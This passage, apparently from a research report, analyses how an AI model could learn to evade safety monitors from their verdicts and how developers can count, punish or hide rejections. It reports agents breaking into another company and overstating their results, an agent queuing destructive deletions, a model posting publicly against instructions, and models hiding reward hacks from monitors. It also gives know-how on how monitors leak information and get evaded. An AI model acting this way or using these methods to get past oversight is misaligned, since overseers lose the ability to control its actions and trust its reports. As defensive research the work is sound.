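A mistaken model can still do harm. Many of the agents in the July incident believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist, and broke into another company while looking for clues about it. The Sophos attacker's agents, which reported more success than their recorded test results showed, are a smaller example of the same problem.

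These weaknesses may not last. When Jhaveri and colleagues simply told models to consider counterexamples or to think in opposites, the average success rate of their reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. One of these prompts reduced the average number of turns Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to find a correct rule from about 11 to under 9.

### The missing count

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It presents research from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). None of the studies discussed so far measures how many verdicts a frontier model needs before it can reliably evade an AI monitor, and it is unclear whether anyone has published that number.

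Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that a capable model would need fewer verdicts than a blind search, perhaps far fewer if the monitor has a simple, consistent weakness. If the monitor's mistakes are rare and irregular, there is little reason to think that skill at guessing rules would help much. Any attempt to measure the number of verdicts needed would have to record separately how often the model evades the monitor before seeing any verdicts, because most of its advantage may come from what it already knows. In that case, a low count would mean that the model hardly needed the verdicts.

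## What happens when the monitor's verdicts are used in training?

A monitor's verdicts can shape a model's behaviour through training even if the model never notices or remembers them. Someone may use a log of flags the model never saw to choose the next version's training data months later.

### How verdicts reach the weights

The most direct route is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a common method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times (16 in their experiments) and the program compares the attempts with one another. Attempt *i* gets a credit of

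(Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the reward were just the monitor's verdict, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the monitor accepts all 16 attempts in a group, none is better than average and the weights don't change. If it rejects one, that attempt gets a credit of −3.9 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. A monitor that rejected 1% of attempts at random would reject at least one attempt in only about 15% of groups. Most verdicts would then have no effect, and training would depend almost entirely on the few rejections, which also supply most of a verdict's entropy.

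A developer can also use the monitor as a filter, discarding whatever it rejected from a model's past work and training on the rest. The developer could easily do this without thinking of it as training against a monitor, because the purpose may only be to keep bad examples out of the next model's data.

The developer may also train several versions of a model and keep the one that the monitor flags least. That version may behave best, or it may misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The number of versions limits how much harm this can do. If one version in a thousand misbehaved in a way that the monitor never catches, choosing among 16 versions would raise the chance of keeping such a version from 0.1% to at most 1.6%. But the effect can build up if each chosen version becomes the starting point for the next round.

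*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares what happens when developers optimise weights, outputs or prompts against a flawed grader. In one example from contract analysis, exploiting an AI grader produced a 100% pass rate on 47 test cases, compared with an honest baseline of 68.1%.

### More verdicts than years of work

AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer guesses that one OpenAI run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If an average attempt took 100,000 tokens, a monitor that judged each attempt once would issue 100 million verdicts. At the rate in the Codex snapshot, agents would have to take about 1.4 billion actions to receive that many.

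Even if the monitor judged only 1.5% of the attempts, it would issue 1.5 million verdicts, about twenty times as many as a team of 10,000 agents would receive at that rate if each agent took 100 actions. These figures are rough and rest on a guess, but even if the guess were ten times too high, the total would still exceed the team's.

### When the grader's score stops meaning anything

The main evidence on how so much grading affects a model comes from work on *reward models*, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared a reward model's score with the true quality of the answers, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgments, which would have been too expensive to collect in the numbers required. They trained other reward models on the gold-standard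 model's labels and then optimised answers against these imperfect copies, or *proxies*. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy's kept rising, which they called *overoptimization*.

They used two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

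where α and β are fitted constants and *d* is the square root of how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero when *d* has doubled.

The distance here is the *KL divergence*. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new procedure makes each answer than the original model did, and average over the answers that the new procedure produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. The usual formula for best-of-n is

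log n − (n − 1)/n

so for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Going from a thousand answers to a million adds only another 6.9.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this formula is an upper limit and that the real shift can be smaller. It can be much smaller when the monitor only labels answers as accepted or rejected. If the monitor accepts a share *a* of a model's answers, picking an accepted one shifts the answers by at most log(1/*a*) nats, however many the developer generates. For a monitor that accepts 99% of answers, that limit is 0.01 nats, so selecting on its verdicts alone barely changes the model's answers.

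The formula therefore gives a limit on how far selection can move a model's outputs. Together with the fitted constants, it can also predict when true quality will start to fall. It doesn't predict whether the outputs will move towards good behaviour or towards the monitor's blind spots, and 5.9 nats doesn't measure how much the model evades the monitor. The formula also doesn't show how many verdicts reinforcement learning would need. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects outputs only while the selection is being applied.

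### Newer results on flawed graders

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data behind the proxy matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among the original answers, *K* is the allowed shift in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

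At 5.9 nats, the gain is at most 3.4 times the spread. The largest dataset in the experiments had 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If *p* is taken as 1, the gain with that dataset is at most 5.2 times the spread, however long the optimisation continues. A thousand times more comparisons would raise the limit only to 6.4. The predicted pattern fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, even huge amounts of extra data would give a developer who wants to train against a monitor little more room for safe optimisation.

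The 2026 experiment by Yang, Guo and colleagues shows the decline in a setting closer to an AI monitor. They trained a model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also tested the model on questions from a different benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. By step 600, the score from GPT-4o-mini had reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points.

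On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak while the weaker judge's score rose, even though nobody had asked the model to deceive the weaker judge. If the weaker judge had merely been too generous, it would have given higher scores throughout, which wouldn't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge has faults too, but the researchers also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like.

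Late in the run, the model received 98% of the available reward on the medical training questions, so a developer who saw only the training judge's scores would have had no reason to worry.

A grader's average accuracy is also a poor predictor of how reliable it will be when used in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy on the highest-scoring answers is what counts, because training concentrates the model's outputs there. For a monitor, the equivalent is accuracy on the actions it accepts most readily. Retraining the grader on fresh examples helps, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

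### A detector used as a grader

In 2025, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank used alerts from a commercial malware detector to grade a small language model during training. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* reports 3,185 training attempts, seven for each of 455 prompts. Afterwards, just over 8% of the model's outputs worked and raised no alert. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* puts the rate at under 1% for Claude and 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, two much larger models that Avery had not trained.

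This is a large relative improvement but still far from reliable evasion. The detector judged only attempts that worked, so it gave fewer than 3,185 verdicts. Avery stopped because of the cost while the training score was still rising, so 8% is not necessarily the limit.

The feedback also carried more information than an accept-or-reject verdict, because the grade depended on how many alerts an attempt raised and how severe they were. A verdict with four possible levels can carry up to two bits, twice as much as accept or reject. The difference matters most when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand would be accepted, all seven attempts at a prompt fail 99.3% of the time, and seven identical rejections provide no training signal for GRPO, which works by comparing attempts. Severity levels would still show which failure came closest. A developer who keeps accept-or-reject verdicts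 out of training but lets severity scores in has therefore removed the less informative of the two signals.

### The case for keeping monitors out

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported in 2025 that lightly penalising bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning can improve its behaviour, but stronger pressure can teach it to hide them. Google has since seen a similar effect. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

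Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* concludes from the OpenAI result that developers should train on what a model produces, and never on the method they use to find out what it is up to. This rule is clear enough for visible reasoning, but it is harder to apply to a monitor that reads actions, because actions are among the things a model produces and developers have to grade them somehow. Developers can keep the grader used in training separate from the monitor used in deployment, but if both are the same language model with similar instructions, they may not be separate in practice.

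OpenAI says it follows the rule for visible reasoning. The Decoder reports that the company has committed not to put direct optimisation pressure on its frontier models' reasoning, even to make it shorter or more readable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training as well as deployment, so the company has to keep the monitor's verdicts from affecting the reward.

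Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the reward has proved hard to guarantee. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. A separate error in Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

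OpenAI made a similar mistake. During the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could read the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. The company looked for damage and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

The remaining concern is that an influence too weak to show up in OpenAI's tests could still add up over a huge run. If the ten-trillion-token guess is right and reading the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of the affected attempts, 1.5 billion tokens of training would have carried that pressure. OpenAI ran several experiments, all but one with more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties it measured held up. But the reviewer was worried about rarer things, such as a model that occasionally mentions a misaligned goal and learns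 to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

### Losing sight of a model without training on the monitor

A developer's models could become harder to monitor even if it kept every verdict out of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, tracked two relevant abilities: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like.

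The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported the reassuring result that models' control over their reasoning falls quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026) found that control instead rose during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's newer Astra-class models. It also found that models trained on the reasoning of a more controllable model became more controllable themselves. A filter or reward that affects one generation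 of models could therefore affect later generations that were never exposed to the monitor.

These results concern monitors that read the model's reasoning, so they are less relevant to a monitor that judges only actions. Where they apply, they imply a higher blind success rate. Ordinary training has already given the model some of the ability it needs to evade the monitor, so it may need fewer of the monitor's verdicts, or none.

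### The case for training on what the monitor catches

A developer that detects misbehaviour but never trains against it has to keep using a model it knows will misbehave. The argument for training on the monitor's verdicts is that it may remove the misbehaviour itself.

Suppose a monitor filters 1,000 records of a model's work, 100 of which contain forbidden actions. If it misses 5% of those 100, it removes 95 and leaves 5, along with the 900 harmless records. If the next model trains on the remaining records and reproduces what it saw, it will misbehave about 0.6% of the time instead of 10%. A ban on using verdicts in training would give up this large gain in safety.

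Whether the gain lasts depends on why the monitor missed those five. If it missed them by chance, it should still catch 95% of any remaining misbehaviour. If they shared a feature that the monitor never catches, the only bad examples left for the model to copy are ones the monitor would accept. In either case, the developer would see the number of flags fall to almost zero.

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its work on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. It is hard to tell whether a model trained against scheming has stopped or has become better at it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from the same project, reports that the training significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. The models also became better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have come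 from behaving well when they thought they were being tested.

Developers can use verdicts without rewarding the model for avoiding them. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI monitored a frontier model's reasoning during training and found flaws in the training tasks that it could then fix. Fixing a task removes the reason to cheat, which seems much better than punishing the cheating that gets caught. But the remaining flaws will tend to be those the model can exploit without the monitor noticing, much as cleaning up detected viruses left the undetected ones to spread.

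Another approach, described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), adds a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one that had been trained against a monitor. But Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

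A developer could also train against one monitor and check the result with a second, different one, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did with their two judges. The developer would have to keep the second monitor's verdicts out of its own decisions as well as out of the reward. Each time it uses those verdicts to decide whether to ship a version or retrain, up to one bit of information about the second monitor enters the process that produces the model. By the counting argument behind Głuch and Urbanke's floor, ten such decisions could make the final model up to 1,024 times as likely to evade the second monitor.

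## What happens when rejected attempts are counted and punished?

In the counting argument, an acceptance and a rejection each reveal at most one bit, but a rejection can be much worse for whoever submitted the action. A social network that rejects a picture may suspend the account that posted it, and a developer whose monitor rejects an agent's action may halt the agent and read its logs. If every rejection is punished, the number of flagged queries may matter more than the total number of queries.

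### The price of a flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues propose measuring an attack by its cost:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that are flagged. Each query has a small base cost, c₀, and each flagged query adds a much larger cost, c_flagged.

In a comparison of attacks on ResNet-50, a query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave the picture its original label. Depending on the method, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. One method needed a median of 1,752 queries per picture, of which 953 were flagged. If a platform closed each account at its tenth flagged query, an attacker using this method would need 96 accounts for a single picture, each lasting about 18 queries.

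Ten rejected attempts is a realistic limit. Under the Facebook rules that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, an account can't post for a day after seven violations or for 30 days after ten, but a user can upload 1,000 harmless photos to one album. From figures like these, they estimate that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an accepted one.

They also found that an attacker could reduce the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though the number of extra queries this required varied widely. When the limit on changes applied to the largest change in any one pixel, cutting flagged queries by slightly more than half took 2 to 3.5 times as many accepted queries. When the limit applied to straight-line distance, the total number of queries rose at least 350-fold. Against the commercial detector of sexual images, flagged queries fell from 172 to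 79, while the total rose from 225 to 311. If each account allowed seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

Accepted queries can use up an attacker's accounts too. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that an attack designed only to avoid rejections can make about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account is allowed ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. But if the platform allows 2,400 posts per account a day and the attacker opens a new account whenever it reaches that limit, the accepted queries use up about 400. A defender can therefore make a cautious search require many more accounts by limiting total queries as well as rejections.

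*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. The cost formula doesn't capture this because it weights every rejection equally, whereas a defender who has noticed a pattern can end the search.

### How suspicion builds up

Suppose each rejection has an independent chance *p* of leading to an investigation. After *n* rejections, the chance that at least one has done so is

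1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rejection has an independent 5% chance (*p*) of triggering an investigation, the chance of at least one investigation is 64% after 20 rejections and 99% after 100. An attacker with 953 rejections would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of escaping investigation.

Counting and punishing rejected attempts protects much better against learning than against a single lucky success. If the monitor also misses 5% of forbidden actions at random, a model that keeps trying has a 51% chance of getting one past the monitor before any investigation begins. For actions that would do all their harm at once, the developer still needs a monitor that rarely misses.

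The calculation fails if the chances aren't independent. Suppose a reviewer always investigates one in twenty kinds of rejection and always dismisses the others. The average chance is still 5%, but if all of a model's rejections are the same kind, its risk of being investigated after 100 of them is 5% instead of 99%.

Reviewers also tire. The website Hyrax reports on a test in which people approved or blocked commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an agent tried twenty dangerous commands, the chance of at least one block would be 98% at the early rate and 64% at the later one. Blocked commands would therefore raise suspicion most slowly late in a long session, when the agent has already seen the most verdicts.

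An AI classifier tested on the same 1,053 commands blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how this classifier now evaluates each action by default in Claude Code. Its block rate did not fall as sessions went on, but it may make the same mistake every time, which would be another way for the chances of catching each attempt to be linked.

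False alarms cause a different problem, because investigators may stop looking closely after enough investigations that find nothing. A team of 10,000 agents might receive 700 rejections, and all of them could be for harmless actions. If 5% led to an investigation, the developer would open 35 investigations and might find nothing. Or suppose that 999 harmless agents receive one rejection each while one agent studying the monitor receives 20. At the same 5% rate, the developer should expect about 50 investigations of harmless agents and would have a 64% chance of investigating the agent studying the monitor.

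A developer can do better by counting rejections before deciding. If harmless agents average one rejection each, and rejections are independent, only about one harmless agent in nine million would reach ten. A rule that triggers an investigation at the tenth rejection would catch the agent with 20 rejections and almost no harmless ones. In practice, harmless rejections probably cluster, because a badly configured task can produce dozens from one agent. The Codex agent changed course after each of its seven denials, which helps because a long run of similar rejections would then stand out.

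### What a limit does to the lower bound

A strict limit on rejections also reduces how much a model can learn, and we can use the counting argument to calculate by how much. If the first rejection ends a model's run, the only history it can act on is one in which every attempt was accepted. It can prepare only one plan for that history, so its overall chance of evading the monitor can't exceed its blind success rate, however many verdicts it sees.

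If the developer tolerates some rejections, the number of histories the model can act on grows quickly. For a run of 1,000 label-only verdicts, the limits are:

| The run ends at | Histories the model can act on | Most it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The first rejection | 1 | 0 bits |
| The second | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| The third | About 500,000 | 19 bits |
| The fourth | About 167 million | 27 bits |
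| The tenth | About 3 × 10²¹ | 71 bits |
| No limit | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

If a model has a blind success rate of one in a million and its run ends at the second rejection, its chance of success is at most about 0.1%. If the run ends at the third rejection, the bound is about 50%, and at the fourth it no longer rules anything out. A real search would be far less efficient than the bound allows, so a limit of ten rejections may still protect a monitor well. But a developer who wants a guarantee can tolerate almost no rejections, and the guarantee covers only what one run can learn. If copies of the model share the monitor's verdicts, the others can use what each halted copy learned.

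### Monitors with a memory

Counting only rejections ignores accepted queries, which may also reveal that someone is searching for a way past the monitor. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a monitor that remembers past queries so it can detect this search. They observed that existing attacks on image classifiers involve submitting long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users seldom do.

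Their monitor stores a compact description of each picture a user submits and compares every new picture with the 50 most similar ones in that user's history. If the average difference is too small, the monitor reports an attack and the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

The two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 detections per altered picture and the other 6,377. The attacker would lose an account with each detection. The best of the attacks designed with the monitor in mind succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 detections.

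Storing each query for 100 hours would cost the service about 14 cents, even for a user who made queries at the maximum rate all month. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker who wanted to avoid every detection would then need more than a year to alter one picture.

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per query, a harmless user who submitted 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing their account if false alarms were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. They also note that their monitor can't detect attacks prepared entirely on a surrogate model.

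An attacker whose account is cancelled learns that the monitor noticed something. Chen and colleagues calculated that each cancellation could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about how the monitor judges similarity. They expected that anyone trying to learn the rule this way would still need thousands of accounts, and suggested delaying cancellations to make it harder to tell when the monitor detected something.

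### The evidence against them

Two later designs, Blacklight and PIHA, looked even stronger. Because accounts are easy to create, both pool all users' queries into one history and reject suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. Blacklight's designers reported that it stopped every attack they tried.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested both of these monitors, the one by Chen and colleagues, and a fourth that protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. Adapting the attacks to the monitors raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The monitors failed largely because an attacker could learn from the rejections how similar its attempts could be without being rejected. A stateful monitor adds a second rule for an attacker to learn, but its verdicts leak information about that rule too.

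Attackers succeeded at least 98% of the time against the monitor by Chen and colleagues, using an average of only 2 to 21 accounts. That is far fewer than the hundreds of detections in the original paper, but the number of queries per account hardly changed. The monitor can't report an attack until it has about 50 queries to compare, so each new account gives an attacker about 50 queries. An attack in 2019 made 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, while one in 2023 made 680 queries and used 14 accounts. The newer experiments set somewhat different goals, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker who needs fewer queries incurs fewer per-account penalties.

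Making the monitor stricter didn't stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false positive rate on about a million ordinary pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In their simplest model, the monitor rounds each query to the nearest point on a grid and flags any query that lands on the same point as an earlier one. They show that

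detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − false positive rate)

where *d* is the number of features, β is how widely the attacker's queries are spread compared with the spacing of the grid, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With one feature, β of 1 and no false alarms, the monitor can detect at most 38% of the attacker's queries. If the developer accepts a false positive rate of 10%, the maximum rises to 44%. The spread matters more here, since with β at one quarter the monitor could detect up to 95% without any false alarms.

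Their more general theorem covers monitors that flag queries within a chosen distance of one another. It has the same form, but the maximum also depends on how much ordinary queries differ from one another. This is a problem for similarity monitors on coding agents, because an agent repairing a program may run almost the same command dozens of times. A search for the monitor's weaknesses would therefore have to look very repetitive to stand out from ordinary work.

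### Two results from 2026

In January, Liu and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. Their method needs a median of only 39 queries, which gives any stateful monitor little history to work with.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's confidence shifts over the series as it would if each query depended on earlier answers. In one test, Blacklight flagged 196 of 200 harmless series of camera stills. The new monitor flagged none of them and still caught all 200 series from attackers.

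The adaptive attacks from 2023 also failed against the new monitor within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues tried only two attacks, on 20 pictures from each of two collections. On one collection, the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although they had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time in tests by Feng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks were therefore probably weaker, and the new monitor may be less robust than these results suggest.

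Even so, the idea seems more promising for AI agents than similarity alone, because it distinguishes repetition from a search that responds to verdicts. None of these studies tested it on text or code.

### A limit that works: failed logins

Login systems have counted and punished failed attempts for decades. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, allow at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. The system must then disable that login method until the user links it to the account again.

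NIST chose the limit of 100 by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of including the right one. NIST sets lower limits where guessing is easier. A PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device may be as short as four digits, and the limit is ten attempts. For fingerprints and faces, the system must delay the next attempt by at least 30 seconds after five failures, or after ten if it can detect fakes.

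These limits work because a wrong code eliminates only one possibility in a million, so NIST can calculate how much each extra attempt raises the chance of a correct guess. A model may learn much more from a rejected action, and nobody knows how often a capable model would get past a real monitor by guessing blindly. NIST's limit of 100 failed logins therefore gives a developer no basis for allowing 100 rejections.

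NIST also recommends ignoring earlier failures once a user logs in successfully. This makes sense for passwords, since a correct password is good evidence that the user is genuine. It would be a serious mistake for a monitor to reset its count of rejected actions after each accepted one, because an untrusted model can get a harmless action accepted at any time and would almost never reach the limit.

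Attackers can also use lockouts against the people they protect. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a page that reproduces a related security requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because otherwise anyone could shut users out by deliberately failing to log in. A developer who halts agents after a few rejections faces the same risk, since an outsider might be able to stop a company's work by tricking its agents into attempting forbidden actions.

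### What a penalty means for an AI system

An AI model can't replace its weights the way a banned person can open a new account, and all its copies run on the same weights. The 96 accounts in the earlier example would correspond to 96 sessions of one model, and a developer who counted rejections by model instead of by session would act at the tenth rejection. This gives the developer a large advantage over a social network, which often can't tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

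The mildest penalty is to halt the session. If the developer also clears the agent's memory, that copy loses what it learned, but other copies keep running and may already have its notes. An investigation takes people's time, but it can show whether the rejected actions were mistakes, which a count can't.

Retraining affects every future copy of the model. But training the model simply to avoid rejections means training it against the monitor, which makes this the penalty most likely to teach evasion. Fixing whatever led to the rejected attempts would be safer.

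Withdrawing the model stops all copies at once, but it is too disruptive for a developer to do in response to ordinary rejections. At the rates in the Codex snapshot, all copies together would reach ten rejections after about 14,300 actions, which is fewer than two actions each for a team of 10,000 agents. A limit that covers every copy therefore has to be based on something much rarer, such as rejections an investigator has confirmed as deliberate.

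These measures can work even if the model is indifferent to them, because they stop it or alert people to its behavior. Deterrence is less certain, because it requires a model that expects the penalty and cares about avoiding it, and a developer can't assume either. If a model cares, a harsh penalty could also push it towards a single serious attempt instead of many small ones. The developer would then depend on the blind success rate being low, and penalties don't lower it. Penalties also wouldn't deter the model from practicing on a surrogate, because those attempts don't add to the real monitor's count of rejections.

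## Can a monitor act without revealing its verdict?

Halting an agent shows it that the monitor objected to something, just as cancelling an account does. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying cancellations for this reason. A developer could try to hide the rejection altogether, but stopping harm usually has effects that the agent can see.

### One deletion, four designs

In the earlier example, a coding agent tries to delete an old software library from a shared server. The monitor might judge that the agent shouldn't.

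With *immediate blocking*, the monitor checks each command before it runs and stops any it objects to. With a *silent flag*, the monitor records its objection but lets the command run. With *delayed review*, the command also runs, but a reviewer looks at it soon afterwards and can pause the agent. With *batched review*, the reviewer makes one decision about a whole day's actions.

| Design | What the agent observes | When the developer can stop harm | What a learner could infer |
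|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate blocking | The command fails, often with a reason | Before it happens | The verdict on this action |
| Silent flag | The deletion succeeds | Once someone reads the record | Nothing, as long as nobody visibly reacts |
| Delayed review | The deletion succeeds, and a pause may follow | Minutes or hours later | Something it did recently led to a rejection |
| Batched review | The deletion succeeds, and a response to the whole batch may follow | At the end of the batch | At least one action in the batch led to a rejection |

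Claude Code uses immediate blocking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that its classifier focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran, whereas a silent flag would have recorded the damage without preventing it.

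The drawback is that the agent sees every block. At Gusto, one of the companies using the system, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

OpenAI's internal monitoring is closer to delayed review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 360 in that hour. If it was then paused, any of those actions could have been the cause, although the agent might guess correctly if one was obviously harmful, such as deleting other people's files.

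Even an hour's delay can be too long. In an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model posted a result on a public website despite instructions to post it only to the company's chat. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cited it.

Telling the agent only whether a batch of actions contained a rejection reveals less than blocking each rejected action immediately. Suppose the monitor would reject 1% of actions, independently of one another, and the agent gets one answer per batch of 100. About 63% of batches would contain a rejection, so by the entropy formula each answer gives the agent about 0.95 bits. A single verdict would give it only 0.08 bits, but the batch answer covers 100 actions, so the agent gets less than 0.01 bits per action, roughly an eighth of what immediate blocking would give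 it.

Batched review can still prevent harm if the agent's actions have no outside effect until the review. The developer can then stop the harm while giving only one answer for the whole batch. This works well for code, where programmers often let changes pile up in a separate copy of a program and have a colleague review them together before they go into the real one. It doesn't work when the agent needs a reply from the outside world before it can take its next step.

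### A million error messages

Cryptographers have been trying to hide verdicts for almost thirty years. In the 1990s, a browser could set up a secure connection by encrypting a secret and sending it to the web server. If the decrypted message had the wrong format, the server replied with an error.

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that these errors could expose the secret. Someone who had intercepted the message could send the server many related messages and work out the contents from which ones it accepted. Each reply gave at most one bit, and about a million replies were typically enough.

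The attacker needs nearly all of those queries to find the first few messages that the server accepts. In Bleichenbacher's example, with a 1,024-bit key, the server would accept a random message about once in 364,000 attempts. By his formula, the first three acceptances would take about 1.1 million queries. The rest of the attack would take only about 11,000, because the attacker would by then know enough to choose messages that the server is much more likely to accept.

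Manger, at Telstra Research Laboratories, found that software using a newer message format, intended to be safer, was also likely to leak a verdict. An attacker would then need little more than one query per bit of the key's length, or just over a thousand queries for a 1,024-bit key instead of a million. The replies were still only yes or no, but each gave more information because the attacker could choose questions whose answers it couldn't predict.

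The designers of TLS, the protocol that now secures most websites, kept the old format and told servers to hide the verdict. The server prepares a random secret before it decrypts the message. If the message is invalid, the server continues with the random secret. The sender doesn't know that secret, so the connection fails a little later, with the same error message as after a valid guess.

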